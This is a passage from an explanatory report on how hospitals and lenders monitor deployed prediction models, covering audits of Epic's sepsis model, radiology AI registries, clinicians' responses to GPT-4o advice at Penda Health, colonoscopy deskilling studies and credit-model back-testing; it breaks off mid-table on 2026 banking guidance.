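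The second version seems to depend less than the first on what doctors already suspect. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. A similar restriction had pushed the first version's AUROC below chance in Kamran's test. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they used only scores up to the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores up to the first lactate test.

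Staff at all four systems could see the alerts, which might have made the model look better than it was. Sepsis-3 counts only patients for whom someone has ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert, which then counts as correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the second version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version. The Mass General Brigham result is more reassuring because staff there could not see the scores and the AUROC was still 0.89.

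### Counting patients and counting predictions

Because the sepsis model keeps updating its score, a hospital can evaluate it either by giving each stay a single score or by testing each prediction separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used both methods on 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. The model's second version was running silently there, without local adjustment. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation.

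| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Score used for patients with sepsis | Highest in the 8 hours before onset | Highest in the past 2 hours, checked every hour |
| Score used for patients without sepsis | Highest in the whole stay | Highest in the past 2 hours, checked every hour |
| Event to predict | Sepsis during the stay | Sepsis within the next 8 hours |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
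| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

Two invented patients show how the PPVs can differ so much. One develops sepsis 30 hours after admission and has scores above 25 at hour 5 and hour 26. The other never develops sepsis but has scores above 25 at six hourly checks. Counted per patient, one alert is true and one is false, so the PPV is 50%. Counted per prediction, only the alert at hour 26 is true, because it comes within eight hours of sepsis. The other seven are false, so the PPV is 12.5%.

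The AUROC differs partly because patients without sepsis had shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. A short stay gives the model few chances to produce a high score by mistake. The per-prediction analysis compares patients at the same hour of their stay and averages the results. Someone who goes home from the emergency department after three hours is easy to distinguish from a patient with sepsis, but is no longer in the comparison at hour 20.

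Both AUROCs are correct, but they measure different things. The per-patient figure, 0.86, measures how well the model's highest score during a stay separates stays with sepsis from stays without it. The per-prediction figure, 0.62, measures how well a current score predicts who will develop sepsis in the next eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues consider the per-patient figure too optimistic because the analyst has to know when sepsis began to choose the right eight hours, and a nurse looking at an alert does not know that. They also accept that the per-prediction figure depends on choices such as the length of the window, and that neither method is best for every purpose.

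A hospital can choose between the per-patient and per-prediction PPV based on what staff do after an alert. The per-patient PPV is a good guide to the extra work if the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, but the per-prediction PPV is a much better guide if every alert sends a nurse to the bedside. The four-system results also varied with the time window. Staff would need to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 4 hours, 21 to 35 for one in the next 12 hours, and 4 to 8 for one at any later point in the stay.

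The drop to 0.62 was unusually large. Per-prediction AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.86 at the four health systems with a 4-hour window, and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham with an 8-hour window. Those hospitals had all adjusted the model to their own patients, and Tuttle and colleagues expect the same step would improve results at Tufts. The hour-by-hour averaging may also have contributed to the drop. A per-prediction figure depends on where patients spend their time, too. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.90 for predictions in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

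### Alert burden and patient groups

Alerts at the four health systems were most frequent just after admission and then gradually declined. Based on the published figures, about 5% of encounters at MetroHealth and 19% at Michigan would produce at least one alert at the 60% thresholds. The researchers simulated a common remedy, silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV remained low.

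Silencing can also hide correct alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues applied the same eight-hour rule to the Tufts data, the per-prediction AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that patients who develop sepsis often have an early false alert, which silences the later, correct one. Before choosing a silencing rule, a hospital can test it on stored scores and count how many sepsis patients would have lost their last alert before onset.

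The four-system study also included a fairness audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The model's performance in each group closely followed how common sepsis was in that group. The researchers found no major departures from this pattern that would suggest the model worked better or worse for a group because of these characteristics. The audit reported each group's sepsis rate, typical scores and AUROC, but these don't show how many cases a shared threshold would miss.

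The Tufts results include sensitivity, and by age they look quite different from the AUROC.

| Age | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

The model's AUROC was highest for the youngest patients, but it missed about two-thirds of their sepsis cases because few of them reached a score of 25. In the oldest group, it detected two-thirds of cases but also flagged about a third of the patients without sepsis. A lower threshold for young adults would detect more of their cases, and they have so few false alarms that the hospital could probably handle the additional ones. A hospital that compared only AUROCs would have concluded that the problem was in the oldest group and overlooked the missed cases in the youngest.

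Sensitivity varied less by race, from 57% to 63%. The model caught about 46 of the 77 sepsis cases among Black patients, or 60%. The true figure could plausibly be between 49% and 70%, so these data can neither establish nor rule out a moderate difference from the 63% among White patients.

### Comparing imaging AI with radiologists' reports

About 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorized are for radiology, according to Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. Radiology AI is easier to check than a sepsis model in one respect. A radiologist writes a report on each scan anyway, so the department can compare the AI's finding with the report within hours.

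Many radiology departments do not yet monitor their AI routinely. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. Ten were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. The group's most common method was to compare the AI's results on old cases with the reports by hand. One department had its radiologists add a standard code to each chest X-ray report to make the comparison easier. The researchers sought radiologists with experience or interest in AI, so monitoring may be even less common elsewhere.

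Some departments give radiologists a button to agree or disagree with the AI. One interviewee objected that busy people don't click it, and that those who do tend to click for errors rather than normal results. The clicks are therefore a biased sample and can't be used to calculate sensitivity or PPV. Most interviewees thought hospitals and vendors should share responsibility for monitoring, and one said vendors should not be left "to mark their own homework". But several reported having no paid time for the work.

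A radiologist's report is also a weaker check on the AI if the radiologist saw the AI's answer first. Suppose 100 head scans show a brain bleed, and the AI finds 80 of them. If the radiologist finds all 100, comparing the AI with the reports gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. But if the radiologist trusts the AI's negative results and overlooks 10 of the bleeds it missed, the reports contain only 90 bleeds, and the AI's measured sensitivity rises to 80 of 90, or 89%.

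Some automated systems have this dependence built in. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes a system that checks an AI triage tool by having language models read radiology reports and record whether each one mentions a brain bleed. The radiologists could see the tool's results while dictating those reports. Two senior radiologists reviewed a sample of the reports, which tests whether the language models read them correctly but not whether the reports were right.

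A department can get a more independent check by having radiologists read a random sample of scans, including some the AI didn't flag, without seeing its output, or by following patients to a later scan, biopsy or diagnosis. A British study, *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024), drew scans at random from those that 44 hospitals had sent to a remote reporting company. This avoids the bias of the agree button, but four of the study's seven authors worked for the software's vendor.

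At Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England, radiologists regularly compared their readings with AI output during a pilot of a monitoring service. *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* (Newton's Tree) reports that the service displayed its measures within 20 seconds of each AI result and worked with tools from different vendors. The service revealed recurring image faults and one site where clinicians were more inclined to accept the AI's output without enough scrutiny, so high agreement there would be weak evidence that the AI was accurate. The chief executive of the company that sells the service wrote the account, which gives no accuracy figures, so it is better evidence that such monitoring is feasible than that it works.

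### Why confidence is not an outcome

Hospitals can also monitor imaging AI without a report or an outcome. Fang and colleagues trained five additional models to detect brain bleeds and compared their answers with the main AI's. Confidence in the main AI's answer ranges from zero if none of the five agree with it to 100% if all do. The method works on commercial products whose inner workings are secret, and it warns the radiologist while the scan is still on the screen.

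The confidence measure reflects how much the six models agree, not whether the patient had a bleed. Suppose a new scanner blurs small bleeds so that all six models miss them. The hospital would see 100% agreement and high confidence on those scans while sensitivity fell. In tests on nearly 3,000 scans, the measure's errors were typically on cases that are also hard for radiologists, such as very faint bleeds. The measure also performed differently by sex, age and race.

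Warnings of low confidence also have drawbacks. Fang and colleagues found that the warnings helped when the AI reported a bleed. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the harm from false warnings often outweighed the benefit, because the AI was nearly always right already. They describe uncertainty as only one dimension of oversight. A hospital could give extra review to cases with low agreement among the models, but it would still need to check a random sample of high-agreement cases to find errors that all the models share.

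### The Assess-AI registry

A single hospital may see too few brain bleeds to judge its AI precisely, or may not know whether its results are normal. Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, lets hospitals compare their results with those of others that use AI for the same task. The registry covers 12 uses, including detecting brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and broken necks (American College of Radiology, 2026).

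Each hospital removes identifying information other than the date, then sends the registry the AI's results, scan details, patient demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. A language model extracts the radiologist's finding from the report, such as whether there was a bleed. The registry compares that finding with the AI's result and shows the hospital its agreement rate beside national figures. Staff can look into individual disagreements locally.

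The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* calls the extracted answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it, and acknowledges that language models can make errors. Even rare errors can matter when the finding is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the imaging AI finds 45, a sensitivity of 90%. If the language model misreads 10 of the 950 other reports as describing a bleed, and the imaging AI correctly left those scans unflagged, its measured sensitivity will drop to 45 of 60, or 75%. Hospitals should have someone read the reports behind apparent misses before counting them against the imaging AI.

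The national comparison can show that a hospital differs from its peers, perhaps because of a new scanner or software version. It is less useful for finding an error that all hospitals share. If radiologists everywhere tend to overlook what the AI overlooks, agreement will be high at every hospital and in the national average.

The College's 2026 announcement describes the registry's design but includes no results on the tools' accuracy. Participation started slowly, with four health systems fully connected and dozens more preparing to join, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. The College has since launched an accreditation program that may bring in more hospitals. The program will evaluate how radiology facilities monitor AI, beginning with 10 pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation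 program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026).

### How the audits compare with Epic's figures

Without accuracy results from Leeds or Assess-AI, a direct comparison with a vendor's figures is possible only for the sepsis model.

| | Epic's figure | Local results |
|---|---|---|
| First version, AUROC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan; 0.54–0.72 at nine networked hospitals; 0.65–0.84 at the four health systems |
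| Second version, AUROC per patient | 0.83–0.86 or 0.84–0.88 | 0.82–0.92 at the four health systems; 0.89 at Mass General Brigham; 0.86 at Tufts |
| Second version, PPV at about 60% sensitivity | 14%–20% | 13%–26% at the four health systems; 20% at Mass General Brigham; 14.5% at Tufts |

The first version's results at the four health systems come from scores the software kept calculating in the background after the second version replaced it. Those hospitals included emergency visits that ended without admission, which may be why some of their AUROCs were much higher than the earlier AUROCs.

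Audits of the second version have found results close to Epic's figures. Those figures included the PPV, so a customer could have expected four to six false alarms for each real case, counted per patient. The audits do not support a general assumption that vendors exaggerate, and neither does Patel and colleagues' pooled result for Epic's deterioration index, which nearly matched the company's own figure.

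Epic could have calculated some of the figures the audits added, such as PPV per prediction and sensitivity by age. Other findings depend on the hospital, which needs its own records for them even if the vendor's figures are accurate and complete. The share of sepsis patients who get no reliable score in their first hour depends partly on how quickly staff draw blood and the laboratory returns the count. The right threshold depends on the patients and on how many alerts the staff can handle.

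None of the audits measured whether the alerts helped patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that alerts from Epic's model improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in the hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. But the study compared patients before and after launch and identified sepsis by billing codes. If the alerts made staff more aware of sepsis, staff may have diagnosed more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patient survived.

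## How people respond to the advice

The sepsis audits compared a model's scores with what later happened to patients, but a person has to decide how to act on each score. That person may catch the system's mistakes, follow them, or reject correct advice. Decisions made with an advisory system can therefore be either more accurate or less accurate than the system itself.

### Measuring responses

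Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 patients' X-rays and advises an emergency doctor whether each one shows a fracture. A specialist who sees neither the advice nor the doctor's decision later finds that 100 of the patients had a fracture.

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Fracture | No fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | Treat | 76 | 54 |
| Fracture | Send home | 4 | 36 |
| No fracture | Treat | 6 | 10 |
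| No fracture | Send home | 14 | 800 |

The AI was right about 890 patients (80 with a fracture and 810 without), and the doctors were right about 918. A vendor that receives the X-rays and the specialist's findings can calculate the AI's figure but not the doctors', because its data would be the same whether the doctors had followed all of the advice or ignored it.

A hospital that records the decisions as well can calculate three measures from the table:

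- The override rate is the share of decisions that depart from the advice. The doctors overrode 56 of 1,000 recommendations, or 5.6%.
- The share of overrides that proved right is 42 of 56, or 75%.
- The share of wrong advice that staff followed is 68 of 110, or 62%.

The AI's advice is correct in 890 cases, and people override it rightly in 42 cases and wrongly in 14, so they make 890 + 42 − 14, or 918, correct decisions.

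A fourth measure, the change in unaided performance, compares staff's accuracy without advice now with their accuracy before launch. Because the doctors had advice in every case, the table can't be used to calculate this change or to tell whether the AI helped. If these doctors would have been right about 930 patients on their own, the advice made them less accurate, even though they did better than the AI. To find out whether it helped, the hospital needs some cases without advice, or a record of what each doctor thought before seeing the advice.

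The override rate is the easiest of the four to calculate, because it needs no outcomes, but it is also easy to misread. Here are two departments with the same rate:

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 110 |
| Overrides | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Overrides that proved right | 15 (75%) | 15 (75%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 5 of 20 (25%) | 95 of 110 (86%) |
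| Correct decisions | 990 | 900 |

A low override rate can mean that the AI is rarely wrong, as in Department A, or that staff let most of its errors through, as in Department B. A high rate may mean that staff distrust a good system, or that most of its alerts are false, as with sepsis.

Because of selective labels, a lender can check only those overrides in which a loan officer approved someone the model would have declined.

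### Wrong advice at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Its advisory system, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, a clinician clicked a button to get written comments on the notes for a visit. Penda's records therefore contained the clinician's plan before the advice, the advice and the final plan.

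*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) used those records to study how clinicians respond to wrong advice in real use. Thirty Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), most often because it recommended an unsuitable drug or left out an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians followed that advice fully in 25 of the 115 visits and partly in 42, a total of 58%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 49% to 67%. Penda's quality team checked the follow-up records and found no patient harmed as a result.

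Clinicians were much less likely to take good advice than harmful advice. The physicians saw a safety concern in the clinician's original notes in 547 visits, and clinicians fully or partly corrected the problem after the advice in 118 of them (22%). In another 362 visits, the advice was helpful but the clinician kept to the risky plan. Among only the visits with helpful advice, clinicians corrected the problem in about 25%, less than half the rate for harmful advice.

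Part of the gap may arise because wrong advice was easier to follow. The researchers re-examined the 37 visits in which the advice had raised a major concern and found that most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow that kind of advice without changing anything, whereas good advice often requires a new plan. An outcome ledger should therefore count wrong advice that changed a decision separately from wrong advice that confirmed one.

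The results also depend on who judges the advice. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. A deployer that checks its own system can be too lenient, just as a vendor can. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team had earlier checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the advice was harmful, the chance of finding none in the 99 usable cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the team may have counted only what the physicians would have called major concerns, in which case the chance would be about 8%.

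### Alerts that clinicians leave unresolved

In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version that runs automatically. It reads the notes as the clinician writes them and shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate one and red for a serious one. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but can leave their plan unchanged. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to see the alerts. For the other half, the software generated the alerts but hid them.

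Penda tracks overrides with its "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last response on any topic is still red. Korom and colleagues found that the rate was initially 35% to 40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those whose alerts were hidden, so the first group was barely acting on them. Without the hidden alerts for comparison, Penda might have assumed that clinicians had taken the advice in the 60% or more of visits with no remaining red alert. Penda then coached clinicians and told each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among those who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

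A lower rate is not always better, because clinicians under pressure to reduce it may accept alerts that are wrong. Physicians who reviewed the notes found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final diagnosis alert was red and 21% where it was green. The alerts were useful, but the physicians found no error in more than half of the visits left in red, so a target of zero would be a mistake.

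To measure the effect on care, 108 physicians rated notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the alerts. The table covers the main study period, after the coaching began.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with alerts | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

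These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. But the physicians saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down rather than what they did. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

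### The randomized trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether the second version improved patients' health. From April to July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. Research staff phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment counted as failed if, for example, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms or needed emergency care.

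Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The effect was probably between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. As in the earlier study, clinicians with the AI wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

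Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so its records could cover that many patients within months, but only if Penda learned their outcomes. Its routine phone calls reach fewer than half of its patients, while the trial lost contact with about 1%.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The panel then judged whether each clinician's response was justified, and Agweyu and colleagues give these counts:

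| Clinician's response | Alerts | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Clinicians completely overrode 23% of the alerts, and the panel thought only 8% of those overrides were justified. But most of the unjustified responses, 487 of 716, came from clinicians who followed part of the advice. Partial responses are common when the advice is free text, and a ledger that allowed only "followed" or "overridden" would not show them.

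The panel's verdict is still an opinion about a decision, not a record of its outcome. About 98% of patients in the trial had no treatment failure, so many decisions that experts consider unjustified may do no measurable harm within two weeks.

### OpenAI's role in the evidence

OpenAI funded the 2025 study of errors, helped analyze and report the results, and selected the 108 physicians. Penda built AI Consult, and its staff were among the researchers. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but did not help design or analyze the trial. Two of the trial's researchers held stock options in Penda, so the trial was independent of the model's vendor but not entirely independent of Penda.

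OpenAI's involvement is not a reason to dismiss the error figures, because Penda assigned clinicians at random and the physicians did not know who had seen the alerts, which limits how much anyone could bias the result. The paper reports the inconclusive patient outcomes, and the trial confirmed that the notes improved. However, people with a stake in the result helped choose what to measure and what to emphasize. The abstract projects that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 Penda visits a year, but leaves out the finding on whether patients felt better.

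The paper also reports reductions in treatment errors of 19% and 22% based on ratings by two of OpenAI's own models, compared with 13% based on the physicians' ratings. A model may rate notes more favorably when a related model helped shape them, so the physicians' figure is safer to rely on. OpenAI could take part in this analysis only because Penda shared its records of what clinicians decided and how patients fared.

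### Performance without the advice

Using an advisory system may also change how well people work without it. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. The clinicians who saw the alerts may have learned better habits from the AI, or just how to write notes that did not trigger red alerts. The study did not test those clinicians with the alerts switched off.

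Colonoscopy provides a more direct test. A doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, while an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the change. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

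| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A clinic that compared only the days with and without AI would have seen a small advantage for AI, which could have been due to chance. Including the earlier months would have shown that doctors using AI found adenomas slightly less often than doctors used to without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of AI if the doctors in them had already become less attentive when working without it.

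The study had no comparison clinics that never used AI, so another change that winter might explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have been different. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the reason for the procedure was unknown for more than a third of patients. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

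The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

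Later results are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The study counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require laboratory results.

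| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it. For the six experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a loss somewhat smaller than the Polish one is still possible. Three of them improved and three got worse. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so their results are less certain.

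The Norwegian study also differed in that its doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone, but a hospital that keeps the AI could still see a loss when it occasionally has to work without it. A Japanese study that they describe is closer to that situation. Over three years, detection without AI held steady after clinics introduced it, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a "reassuring signal". However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

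A hospital that wants to check its own staff needs a baseline from before the AI was introduced and some later sessions with the AI off, ideally chosen at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, it would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period. That is feasible for a busy department but not for most individual doctors.

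## How lenders monitor credit models

A lender eventually learns whether each borrower it approved has repaid, and banks use that information to monitor their credit models. They record how many loans they expect to default, then compare that forecast with the number that do. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the most detailed official description of this routine in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Regulators replaced the guidance in April 2026, but by then many banks had organized their work around it.

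### Comparing expected and observed defaults

Suppose a lender makes 2,000 loans in January 2024 and sorts them by credit score into four bands of 500. It counts a loan as a default if the borrower falls 90 days behind within 24 months. Before making the loans, it records the default rate it expects in each band, based on how earlier borrowers with similar scores repaid. By the end of January 2026, the 24 months have passed for every loan, and the lender can tell which ones defaulted.

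| Score band | Expected default rate | Expected defaults | Usual range | Observed defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–639 | 12% | 60 | 46–74 | 58 |
| 640–679 | 6% | 30 | 20–40 | 44 |
| 680–719 | 3% | 15 | 8–22 | 14 |
| 720 and above | 1% | 5 | 1–9 | 5 |
| All | 5.5% | 110 | 90–130 | 121 |

If the expected rate were right, chance variation would keep about 95% of results within the usual range. The total looks normal, but the 640–679 band has 14 more defaults than expected.

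The Federal Reserve and OCC define back-testing as checking a model's forecasts against outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model, over the same length of time as the forecast. The separate period matters because a model nearly always looks good on the loans that developers used to build it.

One band outside its range is weak evidence of a problem. With four bands, at least one would fall outside its range by chance in nearly one month in five. The ranges also assume that borrowers default independently, which is untrue in a recession or after a large local employer closes. The lender should therefore check whether the December and February loans show the same excess.

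If more loans default than the model predicted, staff investigate. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should work out whether the gap comes from a factor missing from the model, from the way the model combines its factors, or from chance. Staff might also find that most of the extra defaults were on loans that officers approved against the model's advice, so the model may not be at fault.

The remedy depends on whether the model still ranks borrowers correctly. Here, 8.8% of borrowers in the 640–679 band defaulted, compared with 11.6% in the band below and 2.8% in the band above. The ranking is still correct, so the lender can recalibrate by raising the expected default rate for the 640–679 band to about 9%. If borrowers in that band had, month after month, defaulted more often than those in the band below, the lender would need to rebuild or replace the model.

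The lender should decide in advance how large a gap requires action, because otherwise a manager can always find a reason to wait another quarter. *Model Risk Management* (2025), a checklist for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, covers how often a bank monitors a model, the model's accuracy targets, and what the bank must do if performance deteriorates.

### Loan cohorts

Loans made in the same month form a cohort, and lenders compare cohorts at the same age. The default rate across all of a lender's loans can mislead because new loans have had little time to default. Suppose a lender has 10,000 two-year-old loans, 500 of them in default. It then adds 10,000 new loans, and 50 of those default in the first few months. The overall rate falls from 5% to 2.75%, even though repayment has not improved.

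Cohorts avoid this problem. The table continues the earlier example, with 2,000 loans in each cohort.

| Loans made in | Defaults by 6 months | By 12 months | By 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| January 2025 | 0.9% | 2.5% | Due January 2027 |
| January 2026 | 1.6% | Due January 2027 | Due January 2028 |

The newest cohort had twice as many early defaults as the 2024 one, so the lender can start investigating in the summer of 2026 instead of 2028. If only this cohort is doing badly, the lender may have changed whom it approves. If defaults rose in every cohort in the same calendar month, the economy is more likely the cause. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended such "early warning" measures for models that forecast far ahead, in addition to full back-testing.

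### Rival models

A lender can also score the same applicants with a second model that has no influence on decisions, then see which model predicted better. Suppose each model picks the 200 riskiest of the 2,000 loans, and they agree on 120. Of the 80 loans that only the current model picked, 8 default, compared with 16 of the 80 that only the second model picked. The second model looks better, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, so the lender should follow a few more cohorts before switching.

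The 2011 guidance recommends this kind of test whenever a bank adjusts a model. The bank judges both the old and new versions against outcomes, and if the new version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one. Banks can also compare two models before any outcomes arrive, but the regulators warned that close agreement can give false confidence. Two models built on similar data can make the same mistakes.

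When loan officers override the model, their decisions also provide a judgment to compare with the model's. The Federal Reserve and OCC considered a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, a sign that the model needs revision.

### The population stability index

Defaults take years to appear, so lenders also watch for changes in who applies. The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share when the lender adopted the model. If *e*ᵢ is the original share in band *i* and *a*ᵢ is the current share, then

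PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ).

Suppose each of the four bands originally held 25% of applicants, and the shares are now 35%, 25%, 22% and 18%.

| Band | Original share | Current share | Difference | ln(current / original) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 25% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 22% | −0.03 | −0.128 | 0.004 |
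| Highest scores | 25% | 18% | −0.07 | −0.329 | 0.023 |

The products add up to a PSI of about 0.06. Lenders treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift, but these rules of thumb work badly for small groups. With ten bands and only 100 applicants, the PSI would average about 0.09 even if nothing had changed.

A shift below the warning level can still be expensive. If the lender approved loans in the new proportions, the expected default rates in the first table would give 131 defaults per 2,000 loans instead of 110. The opposite shift, to 18%, 22%, 25% and 35%, has the same PSI but would reduce defaults to 92.

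The PSI also never uses outcomes, so it can't show that the model has stopped working for some borrowers. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 borrowers have seasonal jobs in tourism. After two bad summers, their default rate rises from 6% to 12%, but their applications and scores look the same. The PSI stays at 0.06, and would stay there even if all 200 defaulted.

The total number of defaults would not reveal the problem either, because a rise from 131 to 143 is within the normal variation for a cohort of this size. Only a breakdown by occupation would reveal it, because one group would have 24 defaults when the lender expected 12 and the usual range is about 5 to 19. Many lenders have no record of applicants' race, so they cannot run the same check by race.

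### The 2026 guidance for American banks

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the main ideas. One is outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's outputs with what happened. Another is "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. An analyst who works for the manager who bought the model may understand it well but lack the independence and standing.

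The agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods. They still describe continued monitoring and outcomes analysis as sound practice for checking that a vendor's model is accurate, reliable and fit for purpose.

The 2011 wording was firmer and more detailed.

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
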